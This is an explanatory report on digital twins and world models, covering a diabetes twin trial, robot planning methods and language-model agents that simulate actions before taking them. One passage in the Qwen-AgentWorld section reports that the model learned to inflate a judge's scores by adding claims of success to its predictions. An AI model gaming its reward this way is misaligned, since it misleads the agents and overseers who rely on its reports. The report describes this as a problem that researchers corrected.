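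The most informative medical results come from a six-month randomised trial with 72 people who had type 1 diabetes and already used automated insulin delivery. Software matched each participant to a digital twin of their glucose metabolism. *Forecasting accuracy is not enough*, a paper on how to test such twins, describes how the system re-optimised the treatment settings every two weeks and let participants replay scenarios to see, for example, what a different overnight insulin level would have done. *CDT Researchers Find the Future of Diabetes Management Isn’t Automation* (UVA Center for Diabetes Technology, 2026) reports that the time participants spent in the target glucose range rose from 72% to 77%, about 70 minutes more a day. HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, fell from 6.8% to 6.6%. Participants got the optimised settings and the simulator together, so we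 can't tell from these figures how much each contributed.

Boris Kovatchev, who directs the centre, said in a UVA School of Medicine release that both the insulin algorithm and its user make treatment decisions. *From narratives to numbers and back*, a review of research on living with diabetes, describes the trial's participants experimenting on their twins and then making adjustments themselves. Users could therefore influence the settings, while the algorithm controlled insulin delivery from moment to moment.

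A twin that forecasts glucose well can still give bad advice about insulin. People often take insulin just before a meal, so their records often show glucose rising soon after a dose. A model trained on those records might predict that extra insulin raises glucose, even though insulin lowers it. *Forecasting accuracy is not enough* therefore examines both how closely a patient's twin forecasts glucose and whether it responds plausibly to changes in treatment.

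*Human-in-the-loop AI predictive digital twin to extend virtual precision diabetes care* reports a much smaller randomised test in type 2 diabetes. Ten people received daily text messages with advice based on a twin that the system retrained every week, and they decided whether to follow the advice. Nine others received no daily feedback. The people who got messages tended to walk more and keep closer to their calorie and carbohydrate targets, but with groups this small the differences could easily be due to chance.

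### Sensing people and steering them

A digital twin's uncertainty grows between readings, so anyone who wants a more accurate twin has a reason to measure more often. Glucose monitors and automated insulin systems produce data every five minutes, and more than 1.4 million people use them, according to the UVA Center for Diabetes Technology.

Those people know they are wearing a sensor. A twin of a hospital or an office may also collect data on everyone who walks through the building. Zhang and colleagues warn that a system trained on such data may infer health-related behaviour, social relationships or home routines that nobody labelled. The correction step is designed for this kind of inference. The rule that estimates hidden damage from strain gauges could also estimate a cleaner's health from how long they take to get down a corridor. Agreeing to the sensors does not mean agreeing to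 these inferences, since the cleaner cannot know what the building's owner will later infer.

Removing names gives little protection, because a twin must match one individual closely to be useful, and that match makes the individual identifiable. A medical twin might contain a patient's entire health history, and speakers at a workshop held for the National Academies said that such a twin "will never be completely de-identifiable". The committee also points out that the two-way link between twin and original gives attackers more targets. An attacker could feed the twin false readings, deliberately creating the biased-thermometer problem. They could also impersonate the twin and send harmful commands to the original, or run simulations on an aircraft's twin to find weaknesses that the aircraft's operator does not know about.

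A few firms may end up controlling the data. Because recorded actions are scarce, Zhang and colleagues expect companies that already run large fleets to extend their lead with every deployment. They describe an agency that wants to buy a self-driving shuttle and needs to test it in rare, dangerous situations. The most useful simulator is often the vendor's own, because it relies on proprietary details of the shuttle's sensors and known faults. The agency then depends on the vendor both to build the shuttle and to show that it is safe. Workers can also lose control of their knowledge. Once a firm has captured how a crane operator performs a lift, that knowledge belongs to the firm as well, and the firm's customers may gradually lose the ability to do the work without the system.

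Writing on the philosophy of technology in 2021, Paulan Korenhof and colleagues argued that a digital twin steers its original as well as describing it. Engineers describe twins in similar terms. Kapteyn and colleagues write that a twin's control inputs "steer the physical asset to favorable states". Someone has to decide which states are favourable. In the drone example, the score for each turn is the wing's remaining safety margin, from 0 to 1, plus a bonus of 0.25 for a steep turn or a penalty of 0.25 for a gentle one. A steep turn therefore starts 0.5 ahead, which is half the full safety margin. Kapteyn and colleagues chose these weights to balance aggression against self-preservation, and different weights could have made the drone more cautious given the same forecasts.

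How a twin steers its original matters more when the original is a person. A diabetes twin that scores glucose and weight will recommend whatever improves them, even if that means skipping a family dinner, because its score doesn't include enjoying dinner. This seems acceptable if the patient chose the goals and can ignore the advice. It is much harder to justify in a workplace where the employer sets the goals and the staff never agreed to take part. Steering also makes a twin harder to evaluate, because acting on a forecast can change the outcome.

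Zhang and colleagues also argue that simulation could improve privacy, because developers of autonomous vehicles could train and test more on simulated roads and collect less footage of real ones. Developers would still need real data to build and check the simulator, but they would not have to film again for every test. This is a good argument for road simulators in general, but it is weaker for digital twins, which have to keep receiving data from their originals to stay accurate.

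A twin's owner could still keep less of the data. Zhang and colleagues suggest that once developers have validated a simulator, they should keep raw sensor data only for validation and delete what they do not need. A twin's software could similarly discard each reading after using it, because the update rule needs only the previous estimate, the last action and the new reading. But if the twin later turned out to have been wrong, investigators would have no readings with which to find out when the error began.

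## How an agent searches a model for a plan

Suppose a hospital has a robot that delivers medicines to a ward. The trip takes 40 seconds by corridor A and 70 seconds by corridor B. The robot's world model gives a 1% chance that taking A will delay a stretcher, and the designers score such a delay as 600 seconds. The planner adds the expected delay to the travel time:

cost of A = 40 + 0.01 × 600 = 46

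cost of B = 70

The robot therefore takes A. It would switch to B only if the model's predicted chance of a delay were above 5%, where the two routes are equally good.

Comparing two routes is easy, but the robot also has to choose speeds and directions all along the way. With just five options each second, there would be 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, possible plans for the next 20 seconds. The planner can simulate only a tiny fraction of these, so it needs a way to choose which ones to try.

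### Sampling plans and refining them

Robots that plan with latent models often use the cross-entropy method. The planner draws a wide random sample of action sequences, simulates each one, keeps the best few and draws a new sample around those.

Suppose the hospital robot is choosing a speed for the next stretch of corridor. It simulates 0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 1.3 and 1.6 metres per second, and the model predicts that 0.9 and 1.3 will score best. Their average is 1.1 and each is 0.2 away from it, so the robot draws its next sample of speeds from a bell curve centred on 1.1 with a standard deviation of 0.2. After a few rounds, the samples cluster around a good speed. A real planner does this for every action in the sequence at once.

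Alrasheed and colleagues used this method on Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks such as opening a drawer. In each of three rounds, their planner drew 100 sequences of five steps and kept the best ten, which makes 1,500 predicted steps for each decision. The planner used model predictive control, so it searched again after every step, starting from the unused part of the previous plan. An attempt could last 100 steps, which would require up to 150,000 predictions.

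The final plan is the average of the best sequences from the last round, and the planner may never have simulated that average. This is usually harmless because the sequences have become similar by then. But if half of the best sequences steer left around a hospital bed and half steer right, their average goes straight into the bed. More rounds usually fix this, because the sample drifts to one side or the other. Designers can also have the planner simulate the average before the robot moves, which takes very little computation.

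### Searching a tree of actions

A planner can instead build its plan one action at a time. The best-known example with a learned model is MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019. DeepMind's earlier program AlphaZero had used the rules of games such as chess and Go to search through future moves. MuZero learned its own model from play and matched AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go. It also played Atari video games without being given their rules.

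The search starts from the present state and adds a branch for each action it tries. Each branch leads to a predicted latent state, from which further actions branch off. In every simulation, the program follows branches until it reaches a state it has not yet explored, uses a neural network to estimate how good that state is, and updates the average value of every action along the path. At each state it follows the action with the highest priority:

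priority = average value so far + c × prior × √(visits to the state) / (1 + visits to the action)

The prior is the probability that the network gave the action before any search, and c controls how much the program explores. Suppose the hospital robot has simulated corridor A 15 times with an average value of 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1, and corridor B once with a value of 0.5. If both priors are 0.5 and c is 1.25, A's priority is 0.76 and B's is 1.75. The robot simulates B next, even though A has the better average, because one simulation is weak evidence of B's value. As the simulations add up, the second term shrinks and the search concentrates on the actions with the best averages.

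MuZero ran 800 simulations for each move in board games and 50 in Atari games. Tree search works well when each decision has a limited number of options, such as the moves in a game or the corridors at a junction. Agents that work in software can search a tree of clicks in much the same way. Tree search suits a robot arm less well because its joints can move by any amount.

The original MuZero also predicts only one next state for each action. In the hospital, the 1% chance of delaying a stretcher would therefore slightly lower the value of corridor A, but no branch would show a stretcher. Someone inspecting the tree couldn't tell that the robot had taken a stretcher into account. A later version added branches for chance events.

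### Training a policy inside the model

Dreamer does its searching before the robot goes to work. Training starts from latent states taken from real recordings. From each one, the policy and the world model produce a rollout of about 15 steps, with a predicted reward at every step. A second network, called the critic, estimates the reward still to come after that:

return = rewards predicted during the rollout + critic's estimate of later rewards

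The full version gives later rewards less weight. Training makes an action more likely if it led to a higher return than the critic predicted. The improved policy then acts in the real environment, and the next round of training uses the new recordings to update both the model and the policy.

If each step lasted a second, a 15-step rollout would end before the hospital robot reached the ward by either corridor. The critic would have to estimate the rest of the trip, including the effect of any stretcher further along. Combining short rollouts with a critic can work even for very long tasks. In 2023, DreamerV3 learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft, which requires a long chain of subtasks, without human demonstrations.

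A policy that no longer uses the model is fast but inflexible. If the hospital began scoring a delayed stretcher as 6,000 seconds, a planner that searches would immediately score A at 100 and take B, while a trained policy would keep taking A until engineers retrained it.

### How far ahead a forecast can guide a plan

The robot-arm planners described so far usually receive an image of the finished task. They score each plan by how close its predicted states come to that image. In September 2026, Alrasheed and colleagues published a careful study of when this method works.

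Alrasheed and colleagues first tested how well the world model ranked action sequences, without controlling a robot. They took successful demonstrations by a scripted expert, picked a moment in each and mixed the expert's next five steps with 100 random alternatives. The world model simulated all 101 sequences. Each sequence's score was the smallest distance between its predicted states and a target image from some number of steps later in the demonstration. If the forecasts are useful, the expert's actions should rank near the top. The researchers counted the ranking as reliable for a given number of steps to the target if, on average, no more than 10% of the random sequences beat the expert, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

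With the V-JEPA 2.1 encoder, 0.5% of random sequences scored better than the expert's when the target was five steps ahead, 5% at ten steps and 33% at twenty. Across all five encoders, the score was reliable for targets five to ten steps ahead. The expert typically needed about 33 steps to finish a task, with a range of 16 to 53. In the drawer-closing task, 75% of random sequences scored better than the expert's at twenty steps, which is worse than guessing.

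This is partly because five steps barely change the distance to a remote target. In one task, when the target moved from five steps ahead to twenty, the spread between the candidates' scores shrank to a twelfth of its size, so the planner was choosing between plans that scored almost the same.

Training the predictor on five of its own predictions in a row instead of one raised its reliable range from five steps to ten, but training it on twenty brought no further gain. On three tasks where the planner had failed in all 60 attempts, it failed in all 60 again when it searched ten times as many candidates.

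The perfect simulator described earlier is the strongest evidence that bad prediction was not the main problem. With five-step rollouts, its success rate fell from 92% to 41% when the target was twenty steps away, and the learned model nearly matched it at 40%. The comparison is rough because the simulator's planner measured the true positions of objects, while the learned model's planner measured distances between latent states.

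Longer rollouts did help. When the model simulated all twenty steps to the target, the expert's actions beat every random alternative in every test, even though errors could build up over those steps. But random actions are easy to beat, and a model that rejects hopeless plans can still be unreliable at choosing between two decent ones. When the alternatives were slightly altered copies of the expert's actions, about 12% of them beat the expert at twenty steps, and about 25% did when the alterations were even smaller.

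Alrasheed and colleagues then let the planner control the simulated arm in sixteen tasks, with 20 attempts at each:

| Way of planning | Steps simulated | Observes after each step? | Target | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagination only | 5 | No | Finished task | 23% |
| Model predictive control | 5 | Yes | Finished task | 30% |
| Model predictive control, longer rollout | 30 | Yes | Finished task | 47% |
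| Model predictive control with subgoals | 5 | Yes | Expert's position five steps ahead | 76% |

The 30-step planner tried only 17 candidates per round instead of 100, so it used about the same computation as the five-step planners. With 100 candidates, it reached 52%. Observing the real outcome after every step added only seven points to the five-step planner. The robot can use this feedback to locate itself, but it still has no good way to tell which nearby position leads to the goal.

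The 76% is the least realistic figure, because the subgoals came from an expert completing the same task with the objects in the same places, and a robot that had such a demonstration would hardly need to plan. The image of the finished task also came from the expert's run. When Alrasheed and colleagues used an image from a different run, in which the objects might have been in other places, the five-step planner succeeded 25% of the time. The 30-step planner, which used six times the computation, succeeded 32% of the time.

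With a short planning horizon, an agent can miss risks as well as goals. If the stretcher would cross corridor A 30 seconds into the trip but the hospital robot simulates only 20 seconds, its score for the route will not include the 1% chance of a delay.

### Breaking a long task into shorter ones

An obvious next step is to have the agent produce its own nearby subgoals. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), from a team at Meta, New York University, Mila and Brown University, describes a planner that uses two world models with the same latent states. One predicts the result of each small movement, and the other does so for a longer sequence of movements, which the software compresses into a "macro-action" (four numbers for the robot arm).

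The planner first searches for a short sequence of macro-actions that leads to the goal. It takes the first latent state predicted for that sequence as a subgoal. A second search, using the detailed model, then finds small movements that reach the subgoal. The arm makes the first movement, and the planner repeats both searches from the new observation, using the cross-entropy method for each.

The team tested this on a real arm that had to pick up an object and place it somewhere else, given only an image of the result. The task needs a detour, because the arm must first move to the object. An ordinary planner using V-JEPA 2 never succeeded, while the two-level planner, with the same training data and low-level design, succeeded in 70% of trials with a cup and 60% with a box. On drawers, success rose from 30% to 70%. The 50 trials for each object were five repeats of ten set-ups, and the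 repeats mostly had the same result. The percentages could therefore change a lot with different set-ups, though the difference between 0% and 70% is unlikely to be due to chance.

The most useful check was to give the ordinary planner a subgoal by hand, an image of the arm at the point of grasping the object. Its success rate rose from 0% to 80% for both objects, so the world model was already good enough and the planner had lacked a sensible intermediate target. This agrees with Alrasheed and colleagues' result in simulation.

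The second, coarse model also reduces compounding error. To predict two seconds ahead, the detailed model takes up to 16 steps, each based on the one before, while the coarse model takes one. The detailed model was more accurate up to one second ahead, and the coarse model was more accurate beyond about a second and a half.

Two searches can take less computation than one. With the team's settings for the arm, the ordinary planner makes 216,000 predictions per decision and the two-level planner makes about 98,000. In a simulated block-pushing task, the two-level planner succeeded at least as often as the ordinary planner with as little as a third of the planning time.

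Subgoals can still be wrong. When the team allowed more than about four numbers per macro-action, the coarse planner proposed subgoals that were harder for the detailed planner to reach. Most of the remaining failures on the arm were near misses or errors in judging depth, and the team suspects the coarse subgoals leave out details needed for precise movement.

### Scoring plans by probability

Another approach uses the same search but changes how plans are scored. The usual score compares the goal with a single predicted outcome, which causes trouble when an action could lead to two very different outcomes. The hospital robot can average times, because 46 seconds is a meaningful expected time. But if a plan could end either in the ward or in front of a locked door, the robot should not average the two positions, since the result may be inside a wall.

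Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation*, instead estimate how probable the goal is under each plan. They train the predictor to restore a noisy version of the future latent state, given the present and the actions. To score a plan, the software adds noise to the goal's latent state and has the predictor restore it as if the robot had taken those actions:

cost of a plan = average of ‖restored goal − goal‖²

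The average covers a few noise levels. If the actions could plausibly lead to the goal, the predictor restores it well and the cost is low. If they lead elsewhere, the predictor pulls the result towards a different future and the cost is higher. If the average includes every noise level with the right weights, the cost is an upper bound on −log p(goal | actions), up to a constant that is the same for every plan. When the noise completely erases the goal, the predictor can only return the average future, and the cost becomes the ordinary distance score.

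Hu and colleagues tested this in a simulated room with two identical door slots in a wall, only one of which was open. The goal was just beyond the wall, between the slots. The distance score was best for plans that drove up to the wall opposite the goal. Those plans always failed, but they ended closer to the goal than the average outcome of trying a slot that might be blocked. Planning with the new score reached the goal in 86% of trials, compared with 42% for the same predictor with a distance score. When the same slot was always open, the advantage disappeared.

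In November 2026 Hu and colleagues reported trials on a real arm, with 20 trials for each of five tasks, including pushing an object, pressing a button and picking something up. Given a goal image, the new method completed 85 of the 100 trials. A planner with the same predictor architecture and training data but the usual objective and distance score completed 60. Given a typed instruction, which the distance score cannot use, the new method completed 94. The setting was less new to these predictors than in Meta's trials, because Hu and colleagues had fine-tuned them on 200 recordings from the same arm.

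The arm succeeds less often when it has to follow several instructions in a row. It completed 11 of 15 chains of four typed instructions, or 73%, close to the 78% that a 94% success rate per instruction would give. It decided when to stop by checking whether the planning cost of doing nothing had levelled off. A human judge agreed with that decision in 92 of 100 trials with typed instructions.

Both methods in this comparison searched for their plans, so the result is evidence that one had a better training objective and score. The comparison did not test whether a robot should search at all.

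### Acting without a search

Many of the most capable robots do not search a world model. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduces Google DeepMind's most capable vision-language-action model. According to the Chinese news report *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网, 2026), a humanoid robot using the model sorted metal brackets on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. A second model kept track of the overall job. Google DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials or the speed. Nobody reported a search-based planner doing the same job, so the result shows that direct control can work in a factory, but not that it works better than search.

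*Grounded World Model* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches more directly and found a large advantage for planning. In each simulated task, a robot had to move a particular cube to a particular picture, which the instruction described using general knowledge about things such as animals or landmarks. The 288 test tasks used the same 12 motions as the training tasks but new pictures and instructions. The planner predicted the result of each of 12 recorded motions and chose the motion whose predicted result best matched the instruction. It completed 87% of the tasks. Ten vision-language-action models trained on the same demonstrations averaged 22%, and the best reached 47%. These models moved the robot competently but often chose the wrong cube or destination.

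The planner's task was easier because it only had to pick from a short list. When Li and colleagues removed the prediction step, success fell to 9%, close to the roughly 8% expected from random guessing, so the forecasts clearly mattered. On a real robot arm, with a conventional motion planner supplying the candidates, the system completed 55 of 60 tasks. A rival system that identified objects with a large vision-language model and planned its motions conventionally completed 52, so similar performance was possible without a learned world model.

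Du, Du and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Beyond Action Prediction*. They trained a network to propose an action from the present latent state and the goal. For training examples, they treated later moments in each recording as goals and the recorded action as the right way to reach them. The system proposes an action, predicts the next latent state and repeats this until it has five actions. It carries these out, observes the result and starts again. The system simulates but does not search, because it never compares one plan with another. The hospital robot would simulate its trip down corridor A without considering corridor B.

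Across four simulated tasks at four levels of difficulty, this system succeeded 86.8% of the time, compared with 70.9% for LeWorldModel with a cross-entropy search. When Du and colleagues put the search back into their own trained model, average success on the three tasks they tested dropped from 82.5% to 69.3%. A search will take any plan with a good score, even if the score is good only because the model or the scoring is wrong, while a network trained on recorded actions tends to stay close to what worked before.

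The training data support this explanation. In the two tasks where the recordings came from experts, removing the search raised success by 14.5 and 19 points. In the third, where the recorded actions were nearly random, removing the search raised success by only 6 points. Three tasks are too few to be sure, but direct control probably has the largest advantage when there are good examples to copy.

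It also saves a great deal of time. Each row below compares two methods on the same type of graphics processor, with the time for 50 trials:

| Test | Slower method | Faster method |
|---|---|---|
| Maze (Hu and colleagues) | Search with step-by-step rollouts: 145 minutes, 100% success | Search with one prediction per score: 9 minutes, 100% |
| Block pushing (Hu and colleagues) | Search with step-by-step rollouts: 7.7 hours, 92% | Search with one prediction per score: 50 minutes, 90% |
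| Block pushing (Du and colleagues) | Search: 476 seconds, 59% | No search: 31 seconds, 70% |
| Cube moving (Du and colleagues) | Search: 222 seconds, 77% | No search: 77 seconds, 97% |

The size of the model can affect search time as much as the search method does. The 7.7-hour search used DINO-WM, while the 476-second search used the much smaller LeWorldModel. This comparison is rough because the processors and the difficulty of the tasks also differed.

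Whether a search is worth the time it takes depends on the decision. On the real arm, Hu and colleagues' planner took 1.2 seconds each time it planned. The hospital robot saves an expected 24 seconds by choosing corridor A over B, so a second's computation before it sets off is worthwhile. But at a walking pace it would cover more than a metre and a half in 1.2 seconds, which is too far if someone steps out of a doorway. A sensible design would use a search to choose the corridor and a fast reactive controller to avoid people on the way.

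An agent can also combine the two approaches in a single decision. Alrasheed and colleagues had the vision-language-action model π0 propose eight action sequences at each step. The world model simulated them, and the arm began the sequence whose simulated result came closest to a subgoal. The success rate across the sixteen tasks rose from 65% to 77% and didn't fall on any task. On the assembly task, the arm succeeded in 15 of 20 attempts, up from 5. Scoring eight proposals takes 40 predicted steps per decision, compared with 1,500 for the full search, though running π0 also takes time.

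The subgoals again came from expert demonstrations, which π0 did not have when it worked alone. The subgoals do not explain the whole gain, because an untrained predictor with the same subgoals did worse than π0 alone. However, choosing the best of eight proposals helps very little when all eight are bad, and on four tasks with unfamiliar objects or motions, success rose only from 2.5% to about 6%.

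## How language-model agents simulate before they act

Agents that work in software have the same reason as robots to try an action out first, since a deleted folder or a sent email may be impossible to take back. Their world models can predict text instead of images, because terminals and tools reply in text, and software can describe a web page as a list of its buttons, links and contents. A language world model reads the history of a session and a proposed command or click, then writes the reply it expects:

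predicted reply = f(description of the system, earlier actions and replies, proposed action)

The description includes details that have not yet appeared in the session, such as installed programs and free disk space. If it omits the fact that the disk is nearly full, the model will probably predict that a large installation will succeed.

### Propose, predict, compare, act

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a report by Alibaba's Qwen Team, gives an example of how a forecast can help. An agent has to set up a mailing list on a server running Postfix, a program that receives and delivers email. The agent has configured Postfix to route the list's messages to the mailing-list software, but Postfix still rejects them because it does not recognise the address.

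An agent with a language world model would first propose several fixes, such as changing the routing again or adding the address to the table of known recipients. The world model would then predict what happens to a test message after each change. Postfix checks the recipient before it looks at the routing, so an accurate model predicts another rejection if the agent changes the routing and a delivery if it adds the address. A scorer compares the predictions and rates each fix, giving perhaps 2 out of 9 to the routing change and 8 to the new address. The scorer is often the same language model with a different prompt. The agent then carries out the higher-rated fix, reads Postfix's real reply and repeats the process from there.

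This is model predictive control in text, but it tries far fewer candidates than a robot's planner does, because the model has to write out a whole reply for each one.

Language models can often make these predictions because they have learned from many manuals and error messages. In another of the Qwen Team's examples, a command requests data from a local web server and passes it to a program that formats it. The software that runs the server is missing, so the server never starts, the request silently returns nothing, and the formatter reports an error about empty input. The model worked through these steps and predicted the specific error. But this kind of reasoning cannot reveal the contents of a file that nobody has described.

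### From WebDreamer to Imagine-then-Plan

WebDreamer, an early system of this kind that Gu and colleagues developed for web agents, uses one language model to simulate each candidate click and judge the results. It raised a GPT-4o agent's success rate on a web-browsing benchmark from 26% to 37%, according to *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026). WebDreamer looks only a step or so ahead, and its results get worse over longer horizons, according to *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of text world models. Meta applied the idea to programming with its Code World Model (2025), which was trained on records of what programs do as they run.

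Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Imagine-then-Plan*, let the agent choose how far to look ahead. To teach it, they took an expert's recorded actions and looked for the number of imagined steps, k, that best helped an agent to predict each one:

best k = the k that maximises log p(expert's action | state, k imagined steps) − λk

Suppose two imagined steps raise the probability of the expert's action from 20% to 60%. That adds about 1.1 to the score, so looking ahead is worthwhile if the penalty for each step is less than 0.55. Later training kept a penalty for every imagined step, which discouraged the agent from simulating trivial actions.

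Liu and colleagues tested this on ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks such as heating an apple. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, completed 17% of the tasks when it reasoned and acted without a world model, and 36% when it could consult one. The agent's parameters did not change, but the world model had trained on expert demonstrations and recordings from the game, so the agent also had access to more information. When they trained the agent too, it completed 85%. A competing agent that learned to predict the game during training, but didn't simulate before acting, completed 83%. Most of the benefit may therefore come from the training rather than from simulating before acting.

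### Qwen-AgentWorld

The Qwen Team released its language world model in two sizes in June 2026 and has made the smaller one's weights public. The model covers seven domains: web search, terminals, software engineering, Android phones, web browsing, desktop computers, and tools reached through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to other software. The team drew on more than 10 million recorded trajectories and trained the model in three stages.

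In the first stage, the model learned to continue recorded sessions. The team also trained it on texts in fields such as law and medicine, since simulating a hospital's software requires some medical knowledge. Many recorded replies just echo the command, so the team used only 5% of the text in those replies to calculate the training loss. In the second stage, the model learned from about 7,000 examples to reason before predicting. The third stage was reinforcement learning, with the reward weighted 90% on scores from another language model and 10% on automatic checks.

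During reinforcement learning, the model learned to inflate its scores from the judge by adding phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" to its predictions. An agent that relied on such a prediction could expect a failing action to work. The team responded with the automatic checks and stricter instructions for the judge.

On the team's own benchmark of 2,170 predictions, the larger model scored 58.7 out of 100, practically tied with GPT-5.4 at 58.3. The effect of the training is clearer in the smaller model, whose score rose from 47.7 to 56.4. The larger model did best on software engineering, at 68.5, and worst on search, at 37.8, which is unsurprising because search results depend on what is on the web that day.

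The team tested two uses for the model, neither of which gives an agent a separate simulator to consult before it acts. In the first, Qwen-AgentWorld invented worlds for training search agents, including one with a 2029 ranking of smartphones that do not exist. An agent can't answer questions about such a world from memory, and it won't mistake the invented facts for real ones. After this training, an agent's score on WideSearch, a test of collecting facts from the real web, rose from 34 to 50. An agent trained with a live search engine for the same number of steps reached 46.

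The comparison does not show that simulation is better practice in general, because the team had told the simulator to put only partial answers in its search results. The agent that practiced with the simulator learned to open more pages, while the one that used the live search engine learned to open fewer because the results often contained the answer. In a test with software tools, practice in a simulator without special instructions slightly lowered an agent's score on one benchmark, from 32.4 to 31.5. Practice in a simulator instructed to inject errors and withhold some results raised the score to 36.1.

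The second use is as a warm-up. The team trained an agent to predict replies, then tested it on seven agent benchmarks without further training. It improved on all seven. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, its score rose from 33 to 40. The Postfix case comes from this test. Before the warm-up, the agent wrongly predicted that Postfix would check the routing first, so it kept changing routing settings until it ran out of time. Afterwards, it predicted the right order and fixed the recipient table. Across the benchmark, the share of its explicit predictions that were correct rose from 70% to 78%. The team attributes the agent's better performance to its better predictions.

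That explanation is plausible, but *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (Che, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt it. Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to predict replies in ALFWorld, and its success rate rose from 11% to 37%. They then repeated the training with real replies taken from the wrong moments in the game. Its predictions became much worse than the untrained model's, yet its success rate still reached 35%. Even rewards chosen by coin flip raised it to 30%. The trained agents considered more options and got stuck in loops less often, apparently without needing correct forecasts to learn this. The study used a smaller, older model and different training methods, so the Qwen Team could still be right about its own agent. But higher benchmark scores alone are weak evidence for its explanation.

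### Agents with an exact simulator

WebDreamer simulates every candidate action, whether or not the agent needs it. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, January 2026) reports what happened when agents could decide for themselves when to simulate, using nine image-reading models from 2024 and 2025. The four agent tasks were crossing a frozen lake with holes in it, finding an object in a house, moving blocks with a robot arm, and solving Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. The simulator was a copy of the environment in its current state, so poor forecasts could not explain a failure.

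Each model worked without the simulator, with the option to use it, and with an instruction to use it before every action. These are the average success rates for four of them:

| Model | No simulator | Optional | Forced | Episodes with any simulation when optional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 47% | 48% | 38% | 21% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 35% | 27% | 23% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 22% | 4% | 27% |
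| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20% | 20% | 8% | 7% |

Six of the nine models did worse with the optional simulator, and only GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini did better, by one or two points. When forced to use it, all nine did worse than without it. GPT-5's largest gain with the optional simulator was in the frozen lake game, where its success rate rose from 77% to 89%. But it simulated in only 20% of those games, and the outcome changed in more than 20% of them, so at least some of the changes had another cause.

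The models also answered questions about images, and could use a video generator as a simulator. GPT-5 never used it, and average accuracy barely changed for any of the models.

Performance dropped under forced use partly because every simulation used up one of the at most 15 turns in an episode. When forced to simulate, GPT-4o-mini spent about 12 turns per episode on simulations, which left about two for real actions. Qian and colleagues say that the number of steps was not a main cause of the differences, but their figures show that forced use brought many models close to the limit. A fairer test would not count simulations as turns. The limit matters less when the simulator is optional, because a model that judged well would have stopped simulating before it ran short of turns.

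Qian and colleagues group the failures into three kinds:

- Agents chose badly what to simulate and when. Some skipped simulations they needed, and others ran unnecessary ones or gave the simulator vague instructions.
- They misread the results. Often an agent simulated a single guess to confirm it and became more confident, even when the guess was wrong.
- They had no reliable way to turn a forecast into an action. They kept planning again or repeated the same moves without getting closer to the goal.

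GPT-4o assigned most of the causes, and its main cause matched the human reviewers' in 82% of the 60 cases compared. That is good enough to identify common problems, but the exact share of each is uncertain. Episodes with more simulations also failed more often, but simulating may not have caused the failures, since agents may simulate more when a task is hard.

The value of a simulation depends on how it changes the agent's choice:

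value = P(it corrects a bad choice) × benefit − P(it spoils a good choice) × loss − cost of simulating

Even an exact simulator can make an agent perform worse. In the house-search task, Llama-4-Maverick with the simulator succeeded in 9% of episodes where it had failed without it, but failed in 21% where it had succeeded without it. Because the simulator was already exact, the agent could only have improved through better judgement about when to simulate and what to do with the result.

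The formula can also help an agent decide when to simulate. If both of its options are harmless and easy to undo, simulating them has little benefit and the agent may as well act. If it is about to delete a customer database, a few seconds of simulation are worthwhile even for a small chance of catching a mistake.

### Tests on newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated this experiment with the frontier models of late 2026, but newer studies have tested parts of the problem. In November, Chen and Chen tested whether models can use correct forecasts that a program supplies for every option. They took 1,590 decisions from ALFWorld, each with four possible actions, and had a model rate every action. Without forecasts, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B each chose correctly 85% of the time. Given the true outcomes, they chose correctly 94% and 93% of the time.

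Forecasts that the models wrote themselves made almost no difference to these choices. One reason is that a model can predict the outcome it needs instead of the one its action would produce. In one case, the much older Llama-3.1-8B was standing at a bin that contained a CD it needed. It correctly rated picking up the CD highest, at 7.34. It then simulated walking to the bin, where it already was, and predicted that this would reveal the CD, though the game would have replied "Nothing happens." Its rating for walking to the bin rose from 6.82 to 7.47, so it chose that action.

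Yet self-written forecasts did help over whole games. They raised Qwen3.8-27B's success rate from 81% to 90%, about as much as true outcomes did, even though two thirds of the target objects in its forecasts were not there. Notes listing only what the model had last seen in each place produced two thirds of the gain. Chen and Chen conclude that writing a forecast mostly helps an agent use what it already knows. This might also explain some of WebDreamer's improvement.

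*PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026) tested models on science questions with a scientific simulator as a tool. Five recent models gained between 15 and 41.5 percentage points, and Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet and GPT-5.4 gained the most. Gemini 3 Flash Preview lost 17 points, largely because it often failed to produce an answer. These results show that some current models can benefit from an accurate simulator. But the questions usually required the simulator, so the test provides little evidence about how well models judge when to use one.

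Many forecasts don't change what an agent does. In *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (2026), Gemma-4-26B changed its intended action on only 5% to 17% of the steps where it saw a forecast.

Training can probably improve an agent's judgement about when to simulate. In *WM-R1*, Han and Qian (2026) trained small agents to operate Android phones inside a simulator, which the agents could also consult before each action. Part of the reward depended on how often an agent consulted the simulator compared with other attempts at the same task. If the average was four times, an agent that succeeded after two consultations earned 0.75, and one that succeeded after four earned 0.5. An agent that failed after two lost 0.55, but one that failed after four lost only 0.1. Agents therefore had a reason to simulate less when they could succeed without it and more when they were likely to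 fail.

On AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks, Qwen2.5-VL-7B succeeded 22% of the time on its own, 29% when a fixed procedure simulated its options, and 40% after the training. The same model had gained nothing from Qian and colleagues' optional simulator on different tasks. The training also gave the model practice with phones, so Han and Qian's result does not show how much of the gain from 29% to 40% came from better decisions about when to simulate.

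## How wrong predictions become bad decisions

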